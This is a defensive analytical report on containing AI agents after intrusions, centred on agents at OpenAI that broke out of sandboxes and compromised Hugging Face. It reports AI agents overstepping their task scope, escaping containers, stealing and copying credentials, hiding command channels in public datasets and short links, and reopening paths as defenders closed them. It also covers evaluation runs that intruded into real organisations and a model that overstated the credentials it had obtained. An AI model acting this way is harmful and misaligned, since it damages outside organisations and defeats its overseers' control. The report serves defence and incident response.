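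Copied credentials are a different problem, because responders can't be sure of finding every copy. In July, agents put stolen credentials on the message board inside OpenAI, in an account on an outside storage service and in public datasets on Hugging Face. Some of the copies were encrypted. Deleting the copies that responders find is sensible, but others may remain, so the credential itself has to stop working. Replacing a key that an agent could read is usually quicker than trying to prove the agent never used it.

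The company may not control the revocation. On 12 July, agents took dozens of API keys that other companies had issued to Hugging Face, according to OpenAI. Each issuer has its own revocation procedure and delay. Hugging Face also recommended that its users replace their access tokens as a precaution, but that depends on each user acting.

Other secrets are on no list at all, like the key in the first invented example that somebody copied to machine B and forgot. A company can search its files for text that looks like a password or key, but it will miss some. Checking where each credential is still in use can help. If somebody replaces an administrator's key and a forgotten program immediately fails, that program had another copy of the old key.

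Good measurements of how long it takes to replace every credential are hard to find, and Hugging Face's disclosure gives no finishing date for its wider rotation. SANS tells security teams to ask how long a full rotation would take them, and when they last did one "for real rather than on paper".

If a company has to replace 956 secrets, as many as the agents read at OpenAI, and each takes one person ten minutes, the job takes about 159 hours, or 40 hours for a team of four working without a break. Software that replaces one every ten seconds would finish in under three hours, though somebody would still have to repair whatever breaks. An agent can keep using the remaining secrets until they are replaced, so a company that works by hand has to start with the credentials that give access to the most others.

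Preparation can save a lot of this time. AWS's *Revoke user access* describes how to cut off somebody who logs in through the company's single sign-on system. The company must set up a rule beforehand for the procedure to work, and AWS recommends automating all the steps.

### Short-lived credentials for agents

If revocation is slow and unreliable, a company could issue credentials that expire before anyone needs to revoke them. This is particularly attractive for the company's own agents, which often need access for only one task.

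An advantage of expiry is that it works even if nobody notices the theft. The Marimo intruder took about 62 minutes to start using a stolen key, so a credential that expired after an hour would have been useless by then, as would every copy of it, including copies that nobody knew about.

But an agent that needs three minutes for each step could take 20 steps in an hour, and five even with a 15-minute credential, the shortest that AWS offers. Much shorter lifetimes would mean more renewals, each of which can fail. Microsoft tried shortening token lifetimes for its users and found that this would "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks". The reliability problem also applies to programs, which stop working if the issuer is down when they need to renew.

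Limiting what a credential permits removes arrows from the graph from the start, such as the one from the storage token to commands on B, whereas a short lifetime removes a point only when the credential expires. The two measures work best together, in a token that covers one agent, one task and one set of files and expires when the task should be over. Giving each agent its own token also solves the problem of shared credentials, because the company can revoke one agent's token without interrupting the others.

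Neither measure helps much while the agent can still request new credentials. The temporary credentials on Hugging Face's workers were already short-lived compared with a password, but the machines could always get more, and so could anyone running commands on them. Even if each credential lasts only 15 minutes, such an agent has access for as long as it keeps its foothold.

A company should therefore control token renewal from a separate system that the agent can't change, and that system should issue another token only while the task is still approved. Once the approval ends, access ends within one token lifetime, even if nobody knows where copies of the token are. If the agent itself holds a refresh token that lasts two weeks, the short lifetime of its access tokens offers much less protection than it seems to.

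*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) goes further and proposes that Google and other companies decide on access for each action instead of each login. In one example, an AI sales assistant with permission to read sales reports asks for a secret strategy document. An older system would check the identities of the assistant and the employee who gave it the task, find both valid and let the request through. The proposed system would also consider that this employee works only on financial customers in one region and has recently been trying to open unrelated files. It could then require approval, or withdraw some or all of the assistant's access partway through the task.

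This would reduce the dependence on token lifetimes, because a valid token would no longer be enough for access. It might even help against a stolen signing key, since an agent that forged a token for the file converter would still have to behave like a file converter. However, somebody has to describe normal behaviour well enough for software to judge it in a fraction of a second, and an agent whose harmful actions look like its ordinary work would still get through. Valente and Zalewski describe the design as one Google is still moving towards, and they keep fixed rules underneath the AI's judgement.

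## What can network segmentation stop once an agent is inside?

If an agent has stolen credentials that still work, a network barrier can stop it from reaching the systems that accept them, even if nobody knows which credentials it has. But every barrier has to let some traffic through so that people can work, and in July 2026 the agents made much of their progress over connections that had a legitimate purpose.

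### Barriers before and during an intrusion

Segmentation built in advance works even when nobody has noticed the agent. If machine A in the invented company can reach only machine B, an agent on A can't contact the payroll system directly. But staff have to work within the same limits every day, so they tend to write loose rules, and the rules go out of date as people add programs. OpenAI warns that gaps can come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks.

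Isolation imposed during an incident can be much stricter than permanent segmentation, because it only has to last hours or days. Responders can cut a machine off from everything except the computer they use to examine it. But they have to detect the agent first, and they must still control the system that applies the block. An agent with administrator rights over that system may be able to lift the block.

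| Level | Barrier built in advance | Isolation during an incident | What either can leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host (one physical or virtual machine) | Rules on which addresses it may contact | Rules that allow only the responders' computer | Permitted traffic and connections that are already open |
| Container (a program with a restricted view of its host) | Its own files, processes and network | Stopping it or cutting its network access | The host's kernel, the core of its operating system |
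| Cluster | Rules on which programs may contact each other | A rule that denies a program all traffic | Programs that use a host's own network connection |
| Cloud account | Separate accounts with separate administrators | Cutting the account's links to other accounts | Credentials that work in more than one account |

Even isolating a single host can go wrong. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, keeps a machine's network rules in lists called security groups. According to AWS's *Security group rules*, a new group allows all outbound traffic until somebody changes it. AWS also combines the rules of every group attached to a machine, and these groups can only allow traffic, not forbid it. If a responder attaches a strict quarantine group but forgets to remove the old one, the agent can still use every connection the old one allowed.

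Containers hide other processes, files and networks from a program but share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let the program out, as The Stack explains. This is how agents at OpenAI gained root on Artifactory's host machine on 19 July. After such an escape, network rules for the container don't help much. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, by a container specialist, advises companies to stop running untrusted code on a shared kernel.

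In a Kubernetes cluster, all pods can contact each other unless an administrator writes a network policy, which selects some pods and lists the traffic they may send or receive. The policy works only if the cluster's network software enforces it, and it usually doesn't cover a pod that uses the host's own network connection. On 12 July, an agent started such a pod in one of Hugging Face's connected clusters. A company therefore also needs rules on which pods may start.

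Separate clusters and cloud accounts offer more protection, but only while nothing has broad rights in several of them. Hugging Face's clusters were separate, but one shared credential gave the agents administrator rights over more than one. Cloud boundaries are also settings that anyone with the right credentials can change. At OpenAI, agents used stolen cloud credentials to create load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to machines inside. The agents could therefore open a path through the boundary without breaking its rules.

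### Why a new block may not end an old connection

Many firewalls check their rules only when a connection opens. They record the connection and use that record to allow the rest of its traffic. If a responder later removes the rule that allowed the connection, new connections fail but the old one can continue.

AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking* gives the example of SSH, a common way to run commands on another machine. If AWS is tracking an SSH session, the session continues after an administrator changes the rules to bar new connections from the same address. The same document says AWS generally doesn't track traffic under rules that allow all addresses in both directions, and cuts that traffic immediately when somebody removes the rule. So removing a narrow rule may leave an agent connected, while removing a rule open to all addresses in both directions cuts it off.

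Other systems behave differently:

- T-Systems' *Does a Security Group Rule or a Firewall Rule Immediately Take Effect* explains that its cloud clears the records after any change to a security group, so the new rules apply at once. Changes to its separate firewall rules take about 120 seconds.
- Huawei Cloud's *Does a New Security Group Rule or Network ACL Rule Take Effect* describes the same clearing for incoming connections, but changes to outbound rules affect only new connections.
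- Red Hat's *Bug 2097324* concerns one version of OpenStack, software for running a private cloud. Active connections there continued until they ended by themselves, and Red Hat knew of no workaround.
- Kubernetes leaves the choice to the cluster's network software.

How much this matters depends on the agent's command channel. A program that checks a website for new commands every few seconds will probably open a new connection soon, and the block will stop it then. But an SSH session or a VPN tunnel can stay open for hours, so after adding a block, responders should list the open connections and end them, for example by killing the programs that use them. AWS also offers network access control lists, which keep no record of connections and so check all traffic against the current rules.

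### The package server

OpenAI's isolated sandboxes shared a package server, Artifactory, that could reach the internet. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls this "a classic security isolation/segregation failure" and argues that sandbox designers should expect an intruder to break out eventually. That's fair, though some shared source of packages was hard to avoid. OpenAI didn't have to let the server contact the internet in response to any sandbox request.

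Barring Artifactory from contacting the internet at all would have cut this path. A separate system, out of the sandboxes' reach, would download approved packages and copy them across. A program that needed an unapproved package would have to wait or fail. This might make the problem worse, because more agents would get stuck and start probing, although they would find less. On 8 May, for example, an agent tried to get online through Artifactory because its task depended on Google Drive files that it couldn't open.

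A milder rule would let Artifactory contact only a short list of storage sites for packages, which would be less disruptive but also less reliable. On 13 July, agents put a malicious package in an account on an outside storage service and had Artifactory fetch it, which let them run commands on Artifactory. If that service had been on the list, the rule would have let the package in.

An attack could also spread from one run to another through the server. On 9 July, an agent replaced a container image (the file from which a container starts) in Artifactory's cache with its own version, under a trusted name. Any machine that requested the trusted image could then have run the agent's code. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did.

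### Commands from a public dataset

At Hugging Face, the agents wrote commands into a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. A program on each compromised worker fetched the commands every five seconds, ran any new ones and uploaded the results to the same dataset, so the agents never had to contact the workers directly.

Cutting the workers off from the rest of the internet would not have stopped this, because their job was to open datasets from that site. Each worker would have to be limited to reading the dataset it is currently processing and writing to the place where its results belong. An ordinary firewall can't enforce that, since all the datasets are at the same address. Hugging Face would need to put a proxy (a server that passes requests on) between the workers and the site, and the proxy would have to track each worker's current job.

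The proxy would be one more component to maintain, and if it failed, all dataset processing would stop. Datasets that refer to files elsewhere would also stop loading unless the proxy made exceptions. A simpler measure would be an alarm for repeated requests for the same file. A program that checks for commands every five seconds makes 17,280 requests a day, and a worker has little reason to fetch the same small file that often.

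### The VPN key

The stolen VPN key was for Tailscale's service. Hugging Face used it to add machines that run automated tests, but the key was reusable, and anyone who had it could add a machine. Tailscale's own account, published in July, says the agents used it to enrol 181 devices. noze describes these as devices that the agents reached, but Tailscale runs the service and is more likely to be right.

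The accounts also differ on when the agents first used the key. In OpenAI's timeline, they enrolled the outside launchpad late on 12 July, more than 26 hours after they took the key. But noze reports that they enrolled a compromised Hugging Face machine at 21:23 on 11 July, only 65 minutes after the theft. If so, the longer gap applies only to the outside machine, and Hugging Face had much less time to replace the key before the agents used it.

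The VPN should have accepted a new device only with proof that it was one of Hugging Face's test machines. Tailscale recommends having the platform that runs a machine confirm the machine's identity, so there is no reusable key to steal. Limiting what test machines can reach would also have helped, but probably not enough to protect the source code, because test machines usually need the code they test.

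Most of the work in segmenting a network is setup. Tailscale writes of a related measure, a store that issues short-lived credentials, "When security requires work, people don't do it." Tailscale can also bind a device's identity to a security chip so that nobody can copy it, but it had to turn this off by default on Linux and Windows because the chips caused problems on some users' machines.

### Blocking bad addresses or denying everything else

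The least disruptive response is to block the addresses the agent has used, but this works poorly against an agent that changes routes quickly. noze reports that the July agents' main command channel used more than a hundred single-use addresses on one public service, along with other public sites. By the time a responder blocked one of these addresses, the agents would have been done with it. Lists of known malicious sites wouldn't have helped either, because these services have good reputations.

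Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a September investigation by outside researchers, reports that the agents had created almost a million short links, mostly through one public service. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used such services but didn't know about this list of links, which was still publicly available more than two months after the attack.

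Blocking the whole service would have disabled all its links with a single rule, so broad blocks are more useful than narrow ones. But there are many similar services an agent could switch to. *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the agent changed routes and rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed a path. Automatic refusals probably closed most of those paths, since Hugging Face's staff seem to have intervened only on the last day, but the agent would presumably have reacted to manual blocks in the same way.

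The alternative is to block all outbound traffic except to a short list of services. The defender then no longer has to guess where the agent will go next, and the agent has to find a way out through a service on the list. Such a rule on Hugging Face's workers would have cut the main command channel that noze describes, but not the one that ran through the public dataset. noze adds that when direct outbound traffic was blocked, the agents sent it through a relay hosted on Hugging Face's own platform.

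A short list is only as safe as the services on it. Suppose each service has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that would let the agent out, independently of the others. With *n* services, the chance of at least one way out is:

**1 − 0.95ⁿ**

If an agent has an independent 5% chance of exploiting each service it can reach, its chance of exploiting at least one is about 14% with three services and 64% with twenty. The 5% is invented and may be far too low for a capable agent with plenty of time. Between 26 June and 13 July, OpenAI's agents exploited four previously unknown flaws in Artifactory alone.

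Letting a program read websites but not send anything to them restricts it less than it seems to. iximiuz Labs writes, "Limited network access quickly becomes full Internet access". Swarm traces report that the agents initially had only this read access, and combined ordinary web services to make it two-way.

Even so, denying by default is by far the better policy for machines that run untrusted code, which need few outside services. It is harder to use on a developer's laptop, which may need hundreds. For laptops, a company might keep a strict list of allowed services ready and apply it only during an incident.

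### OpenAI's new network

OpenAI's technical report sets out a new design for its research systems that assumes agents will take over some individual machines and services. It has four main parts:

- **Virtual machines for untrusted code.** Each virtual machine has its own kernel, so a kernel flaw gives an agent control of that virtual machine but not of the host.
- **Two layers of network control.** One is at the sandbox and the other, which works independently, is in the surrounding cluster.
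- **Boundaries that workloads can't change.** Neither an agent nor a service that it has taken over should be able to open a new route out.
- **No internet access for high-risk work, direct or indirect.** The exception is a service that provides cached internet content for specific tasks.

OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the agent that had gained root beneath its sandbox on 9 July, which is some evidence for having an independent second layer. But the agent then got out through Artifactory, and a second layer adds little protection if it permits the same vulnerable service as the first.

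OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that its sandboxes can still reach. The cached internet service will need close attention because agents have already misused an earlier version, called WebCache. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload used WebCache to set up a relay on Hugging Face's platform, then ran a Google search through it. The new rules allow live fetching only case by case, for workloads that aren't high-risk, which suggests that high-risk ones will get only stored copies. That should be much safer, unless an agent finds a flaw that makes the cache fetch something live.

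OpenAI also plans to monitor approved connections for unusual volumes and signs of data theft, and to have its own models regularly try to break the barriers. Raftari argues for also checking a boundary while the agent is running, because a company may wrongly believe the boundary exists. In tests of Anthropic's Claude models, the instructions described an offline simulation, but a third party had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet. Some of the models got into real organisations' systems without having to break out of the test environment.

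### Checking each action

Network rules control which machines may communicate, but in July much of the damage came from what the agents did over permitted connections. Valente and Zalewski's design for Google addresses this by checking each action on each piece of data, whichever program or route the request comes through.

When a request is ambiguous or looks risky, the system issues a challenge, which might require a person to touch a physical security key or get a manager's approval. If the risk looks serious, the system can impose a longer containment that restricts the requester's access, possibly until the security team lifts it.

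The system works out most of the background in advance, such as how sensitive each document is, so that it can make quick, simple checks before granting access. Slower analysis looks for patterns, such as someone opening 500% more files than their colleagues. Valente and Zalewski expect AI to complete such investigations in minutes rather than days, but that may still be too slow for an attack like the one on the Marimo server.

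A check on each action could have enforced the rule that Hugging Face's workers needed, by refusing any worker's request for a dataset unrelated to its job. A challenge can stop an agent that has stolen an employee's password, because the agent can't touch the employee's security key. Challenges would be less useful for workers, which have no employee to answer them, so the system would have to refuse the request or find somebody to ask. The checking system would also be a valuable target, because an agent that controlled it could approve its own requests. Valente and Zalewski don't test the design against an attacker.

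### How well the barriers have been tested

The July record shows individual barriers holding or failing, but not how often they would do so. Outbound controls stopped one agent on 9 July, but that is a single case. The AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test is more systematic, but it measured how long models took to defeat a whole network. The median was 15.4 hours, and the test doesn't show how much of that time was due to segmentation or how much another barrier would have added.

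Finding out what a given barrier can stop would require running the same agents repeatedly on the same network, with and without the barrier, and with defenders who respond. Raftari proposes a controlled programme to test measures such as independent egress control, but so far it consists of hypotheses. Until such tests produce results, a company that wants to know how long its own barriers would hold will have to attack them itself.

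## What does halting the model itself achieve?

Halting the model stops it from making further decisions, so the agent can't look for another way in after defenders revoke a credential or cut a network path. But the programs, accounts and files the agent has already set up can keep working without the model. In July 2026, some runs also continued from what other runs had found.

### What ends and what continues

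An agent acts by sending results to a model and carrying out the command the model returns. Ending the run stops these commands, which makes it much easier to revoke the agent's access. A running agent with an administrator's token can recreate a deleted account within seconds, but once the operator has halted every run, no agent can undo the staff's work.

Several things can outlast the run, though:

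| What the agent leaves behind | What it can do after the run ends | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| A program on another machine | Carry on with its instructions | Stopping the program and removing whatever restarts it |
| An account | Let in anyone who has its password | Deleting the account |
| A scheduled job, which the operating system starts at set times | Recreate a deleted account, for example | Deleting the job |
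| A child agent, launched by the first agent to do part of its work | Make its own decisions | Halting the child as well |
| Notes, tools and stolen credentials | Save another run the work of finding them | Removing the files and revoking the credentials |

If OpenAI had ended the run that wrote the control script on Hugging Face's workers, the script would have kept checking the public dataset for commands. It couldn't have chosen a new target by itself, but it would have run commands from any other agent that could write to the dataset. Other runs could also access the stolen data. OpenAI reports that a separate run read four files of results from the workers without contacting them.

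Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the company's Claude Mythos 5 model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site where most Python packages are kept. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of those systems, at a security company, leaked credentials that the model used to get further into the company's infrastructure. Ending the run right after publication would not have withdrawn the package, but it would have prevented this further access, because the package could only collect credentials and the model had to decide how to use them.

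A halt that ends only the first agent may leave its child agents running. OpenAI trains its leading models to launch child agents and share work with them when they have a tool for it. The operator therefore needs a record of which agent launched which. It also helps to require permission before an agent can start new ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), outside testers should keep the keys for its models out of the test environment. This should make it harder for an agent to run more copies of the model by itself.

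### Why ending one run was not enough

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. No single agent was essential. About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder. The founder shared its research with the newcomer, which became a leading coordinator. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents that took them often passed parts on to others.

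Ending the founder's run at that point would therefore have changed little. Ending the coordinator's run might have helped more, but the events of 12 July suggest it would not have been enough. An apparently accidental stoppage that day ended the most important coordinators' runs, but the remaining agents had a forged Hugging Face token working about eight hours later and copied the company's source code about 15 hours after that.

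A simple calculation shows why stopping most of the agents may not be enough. Suppose that each agent has a 1% chance of finding the next way in during the next hour. If *n* agents are still running, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

**1 − 0.99ⁿ**

If each agent independently has a 1% chance of finding a way in, the chance that at least one of 700 agents succeeds is 99.9%. If the operator halts 630 of them, the chance is still about 50%, and it falls to 7% only when seven agents are left. The 1% is an invented figure, and the July agents did not search independently. But their sharing made things worse for defenders, because an agent that found a way in could tell the rest.

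OpenAI also kept launching new runs. Many of the agents on the board came from sets that started on 10 and 11 July, so even a complete halt on 9 July would have failed if the company had then let the next set start.

### Finding and halting every run

OpenAI's planned tools would halt evaluations by task, agent type or workload type, and each choice would have had a different effect in July:

| What the operator halts | What this would have stopped | What it could have missed |
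|---|---|---|
| Every ExploitGym run | Agents running on both of the models that attacked Hugging Face | Training runs that could reach the same package server |
| Every run of the main research model | Most of the attack | The GPT-5.6 Sol agents that took part |
| Every workload that could reach the package server | All of these agents | None of these agents, but it would also have stopped legitimate research |

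Another useful option would be to halt every run that had read a particular file or used a particular credential. That comes closest to what responders want, but it requires good records. In July, agents could write to the message board without logging in, so the server's login records would not have been enough to identify the ones that did.

Whichever option responders choose, they need an up-to-date list of runs, with the task, model and machines for each, and a way to send the stop command without the agents being able to interfere. On 19 July, agents had administrator rights over the cluster, so a command sent through the cluster's own software might have failed. OpenAI now advises companies to plan for attacks on their control systems.

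Responders must also block new launches and check that the old runs have ended. When OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, it also removed the test from its index of evaluations, which made an accidental restart less likely. Even so, one version of the research model kept running until 29 July.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a much faster stop. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

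This was an easier job than OpenAI's because the evaluation had only 122 runs and its agents had not attacked the institute's own systems. But agents had been taking unauthorised actions on the internet since 25 July, so the halt came up to three days late. One agent had left accounts and files on the code-sharing site GitHub, with instructions for reusing them. Later agents found and used them while the evaluation was still running, and the institute needed GitHub's help to remove what was left.

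### Who can halt an attacker's agent

OpenAI and the institute were running their own agents and wanted them to stop. When an attacker runs the agent, someone else has to halt it, and who can do that depends on where the model runs.

If the attacker uses a model through a company such as Anthropic, that company can ban the account. The agent's next request to the model then fails, even if the rest of its software runs on the attacker's own computer. The attacker may be able to open another account or switch to another provider.

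A hosting company can shut down machines that the attacker rents or has taken over. This halts the agent only if the model, or the software that runs its loop, is on those machines. Closing the hijacked application at Modal would have removed the base the July agents attacked from, but the agents would have kept running at OpenAI.

If the attacker runs an openly available model on its own hardware, no outside company can halt the model. Hugging Face's responders had the same advantage when they switched to an open-weight model that could not be cut off. The police might eventually seize the attacker's hardware, but probably not during the intrusion, so the victim has to rely on detection, revocation and network barriers.

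### Ten days in September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best documented case of a provider halting an attacker's agents. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its Claude Code agent against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic describes the group as sponsored by the Chinese state and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved major steps such as using stolen credentials.

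Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them. It could not ban everyone involved on the first day because it did not yet know who they were. The group had split its attacks into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and had told Claude that the work was defensive security testing.

When Anthropic bans accounts one at a time, the first ban may warn the group to move its work elsewhere. Waiting to ban them all together would have avoided this, but would have let known accounts continue their attacks. Anthropic's choice to ban them one at a time seems right, given how fast the agents worked. In its example of a database theft, Claude needed two to six hours, and a person then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. An account that Anthropic found only on the tenth day would have had time for dozens of such thefts.

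The bans also left the group's access to its victims' systems in place. In the same example, Claude had created a backdoor account in the victim's system, and the bans did not remove it. Claude had also kept detailed notes on stolen credentials and progress so that the work could resume after an interruption. The group could have given those notes to another company's model without Anthropic knowing, because Anthropic sees only the use of Claude. There is also evidence that the group passed its access to other teams. Telling the victims, which Anthropic did where it thought appropriate, may therefore have mattered more than the bans, because only the victims could delete the accounts and replace the credentials.

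### Runs that nobody stopped

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of 141,006 evaluation runs. It found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest run was in April. In one, Claude took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

Anthropic found these intrusions afterwards by reviewing its logs. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and identified the three incidents the next day. The stop prevented new intrusions but came too late to interrupt these. Anthropic tried to contact all three organisations on 27 July and reached two; neither had noticed anything. By then, at least one organisation had gone twelve weeks or more without a warning from Anthropic.

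The review was also incomplete. In a September follow-up, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. By then, it had notified everyone affected.

Each of these runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so somebody watching would have had time to act, but the runs ended in other ways. An internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real. Mythos 5 was preparing a second malicious package when its session timed out. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic hasn't yet studied that case in depth, but it suggests that giving every agent a way to end its own run would be an easy precaution.

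### Telling, restricting, pausing or stopping

The mildest way to halt an agent is to tell it to stop. Anthropic tested something close to this by replaying parts of the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, 55% when one more step followed the reminder, and 40% when three did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The exact figures may not apply elsewhere because they come from one model's run. But the reminder lost more than half its effect within three steps, which makes such an instruction unreliable in an emergency, and a halt should work whether or not the model cooperates.

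In *MI9*, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) propose restricting a suspect agent in four stages. They worked on the scheme at the bank Barclays and were mainly concerned that a sudden stop can itself do damage. For example, halting a trading agent halfway through a series of trades could expose the bank to losses.

| Level | What the operator does | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Collects more information and requires a person's approval for risky decisions | Everything else |
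| Planning limits | Lets the current task finish but blocks new plans and goals | Complete a break-in that is part of the current task |
| Tool limits | Withdraws some tools or makes them read-only | Read more passwords and keys |
| Isolation | Moves the agent to an environment where its tools return realistic but fake results | Nothing real through those tools |

Read-only access is a weak defence against privilege escalation, which often depends on reading. In the invented four-step chain, an agent limited to reading files could still find the token on machine A. If it could also read files on B, it could find the administrator's key. It could not create its own account, but anything it read might reach another agent that could create one. Isolation is a much stronger defence, though it doesn't affect programs the agent has already started elsewhere.

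Wang and colleagues would end a run only for a critical violation, and only after milder measures had failed. That makes sense for an agent that manages live trades and has started to behave a little oddly, but less so for one that has just obtained an administrator's key, because each failed measure gives it more time. Stopping a test such as ExploitGym loses little besides research time.

Pausing is often the better choice. The operator freezes the agent between steps but keeps its memory and files, so a false alarm only delays the work by the length of the pause. People acting on a suspicion should be more willing to pause a run than to destroy hours of work. A pause can also be selective. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after the July incidents, then resumed most of the training while keeping some environments paused for manual review.

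The evidence for the MI9 scheme is thin. Wang and colleagues tested it on 1,033 invented scenarios, using Google's Gemini models to write the scenarios, produce the logs and score the results. In this test, MI9 detected 99.8% of violations but blocked only about 58% of attempts as they happened. The two existing systems it was compared with blocked 12% and 2%. The test involved no live agent, so it can't show whether any of the four levels would contain one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme needs testing in real use and that an attacker might target the controls themselves.

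### What to preserve before stopping a run

Ending a run can destroy evidence, because some systems delete the sandbox as soon as the run is over. If the operator can pause the agent first, staff should copy the following before they end the run:

- the full transcript, with the commands, their results and the model's reasoning
- the contents of the sandbox's disk and memory
- a list of child agents, running programs and open connections
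- files that the agent wrote to shared servers or outside accounts, with their dates
- the version of the model and the instructions it received.

The transcript is the quickest way to find out which credentials the agent read and where it used them. Staff should rely on the recorded results more than on the agent's own summary, because in the 2025 espionage campaign Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work. A copy of memory can also help. One made at the right moment might have contained the encryption key that the Jadepuffer agent never saved.

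Files outside the sandbox are easy to lose during a cleanup. OpenAI preserved such files before removing them, and they contained the Hugging Face credentials that linked the two companies' investigations.

Transcripts can remain useful for a long time. Anthropic could find the January incident in August only because it had kept the records. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other cases as serious. A reliable record of which runs had internet access would have made that search much smaller.

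An operator that can't pause the agent should end the run and accept the loss of whatever was in memory. Waiting to copy all of the memory while the agent is still working could give it time to reach another system, which would leave more to investigate.

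## When should containment happen without waiting for a person?

Automatic containment stops an agent without giving it the extra minutes a person would need to read the alert and decide. But it will sometimes respond to a false alarm and interrupt real work. Whether to use it depends on how likely the alert is to be real and how the damage an agent could do during the delay compares with the harm of interrupting real work.

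### A threshold for acting at once

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *C* the cost of a needless interruption, and *D* the extra loss if the company waits for a person during a real intrusion. Acting at once costs *C* if the alert is false, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Waiting costs *D* if the alert is real, so its expected cost is *pD*. (A real intrusion will interrupt work either way, so that interruption doesn't count.) The company should act at once when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means:

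**p > C/(C + D)**

Suppose, for illustration, that isolating a server needlessly would cost $50,000 and that waiting would add $400,000 to the loss from a real intrusion. The company should then isolate the server whenever the chance of a real intrusion is above 50,000/450,000, or about 11%, even if the alert is probably false. At that threshold, it would isolate the server by mistake eight times for each real intrusion, and those eight mistakes would cost $400,000, the same amount that waiting would add to the loss from the real one.

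If *D* is ten times smaller, at $40,000, the threshold rises to about 56%, and the company should wait for a person unless the alert is more likely than that to be real.

The formula assumes that acting at once prevents the whole extra loss. If it prevents only a share *q*, the threshold becomes C/(C + qD). With the original figures, the threshold rises from 11% to 20% if the measure prevents half the loss. Revoking one token from an agent that also holds the signing key usually prevents very little of the loss, so it may not justify much disruption.

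In practice, companies don't know *p* well. *p* depends on both how common intrusions are and how good the detector is. Suppose a detector flags 90% of malicious events and 1% of legitimate ones. An alert has about a 48% chance of being real if one event in 100 is malicious, but under 1% if one in 10,000 is. Isolating the $50,000 server at once would be justified only in the first case.

Past performance may not carry over to new attacks either. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested detection systems on a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. The best complete system found 61% of attacks at about six false alarms a day, but only 17% of attacks of types it had not been tuned on. On a real log from Los Alamos National Laboratory that included activity by a red team (testers playing the intruder), the systems found the red team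 only once within their limit of ten false alarms a day.

*D* is even harder to estimate because it depends on what the agent will find next. Others may also bear some of it. After OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, Hugging Face suffered much of the damage. A company that counts only its own losses will set its threshold too high.

*C* is the easiest of the three to estimate, since most companies have had outages. A company could roughly estimate *C* and *D* for each kind of machine in advance. Where *D* is far larger than *C*, the company doesn't need a precise value of *p*.

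### Choosing measures that staff can undo

A company can also reduce *C* by choosing a measure that staff can quickly undo. Suppose the $50,000 comes from a 50-minute outage at $1,000 a minute. If staff can check the alert and reconnect the server in ten minutes, a false alarm costs $10,000, and the threshold falls from 11% to about 2.4%.

| Measure | How staff undo it | What a false alarm still costs |
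|---|---|---|
| Pausing a run | Resume it | A delay |
| Ending a session | Let the user log in again | Unsaved work |
| Isolating a host | Reconnect it | Whatever the machine should have done in the meantime |
| Rotating a key | Give the new key to every program that needs it | Failures in the programs that staff miss |
| Deleting data | Restore a backup, if there is one | Newer data, and possibly evidence |

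A common proposal is to let software carry out reversible measures and leave irreversible ones to a person. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) cites research that similarly concludes that irreversible actions need explicit authorisation. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which concerns AI agents that manage Kubernetes clusters, also varies permissions by environment. On live systems, its agents can read and propose changes freely, need approval to make changes, and cannot delete anything. In a development environment, they can make changes alone but need approval to delete anything.

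A measure that is easy to undo can still do more harm than one that isn't. Staff can reconnect a payment server with one click, but they can't recover the sales lost while it was offline. Ending an employee's session may permanently destroy a few minutes of work, which is usually a much smaller loss.

### Sentinel-RL

Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, describe a system built on this idea at Indiana University. They don't trust a language model to choose which machine to isolate, because a large company's network doesn't fit into the model's context and the model may guess. Sentinel-RL therefore divides the work:

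1. An alarm goes off when one machine makes 25 logins within ten seconds.
2. A neural network summarises the logins around that machine. A second model, trained by trial and error, chooses which records to check and gives a verdict. It must have evidence from at least two sources first.
3. One language model explains the recommendation to the analyst, and another checks that the evidence supports it.

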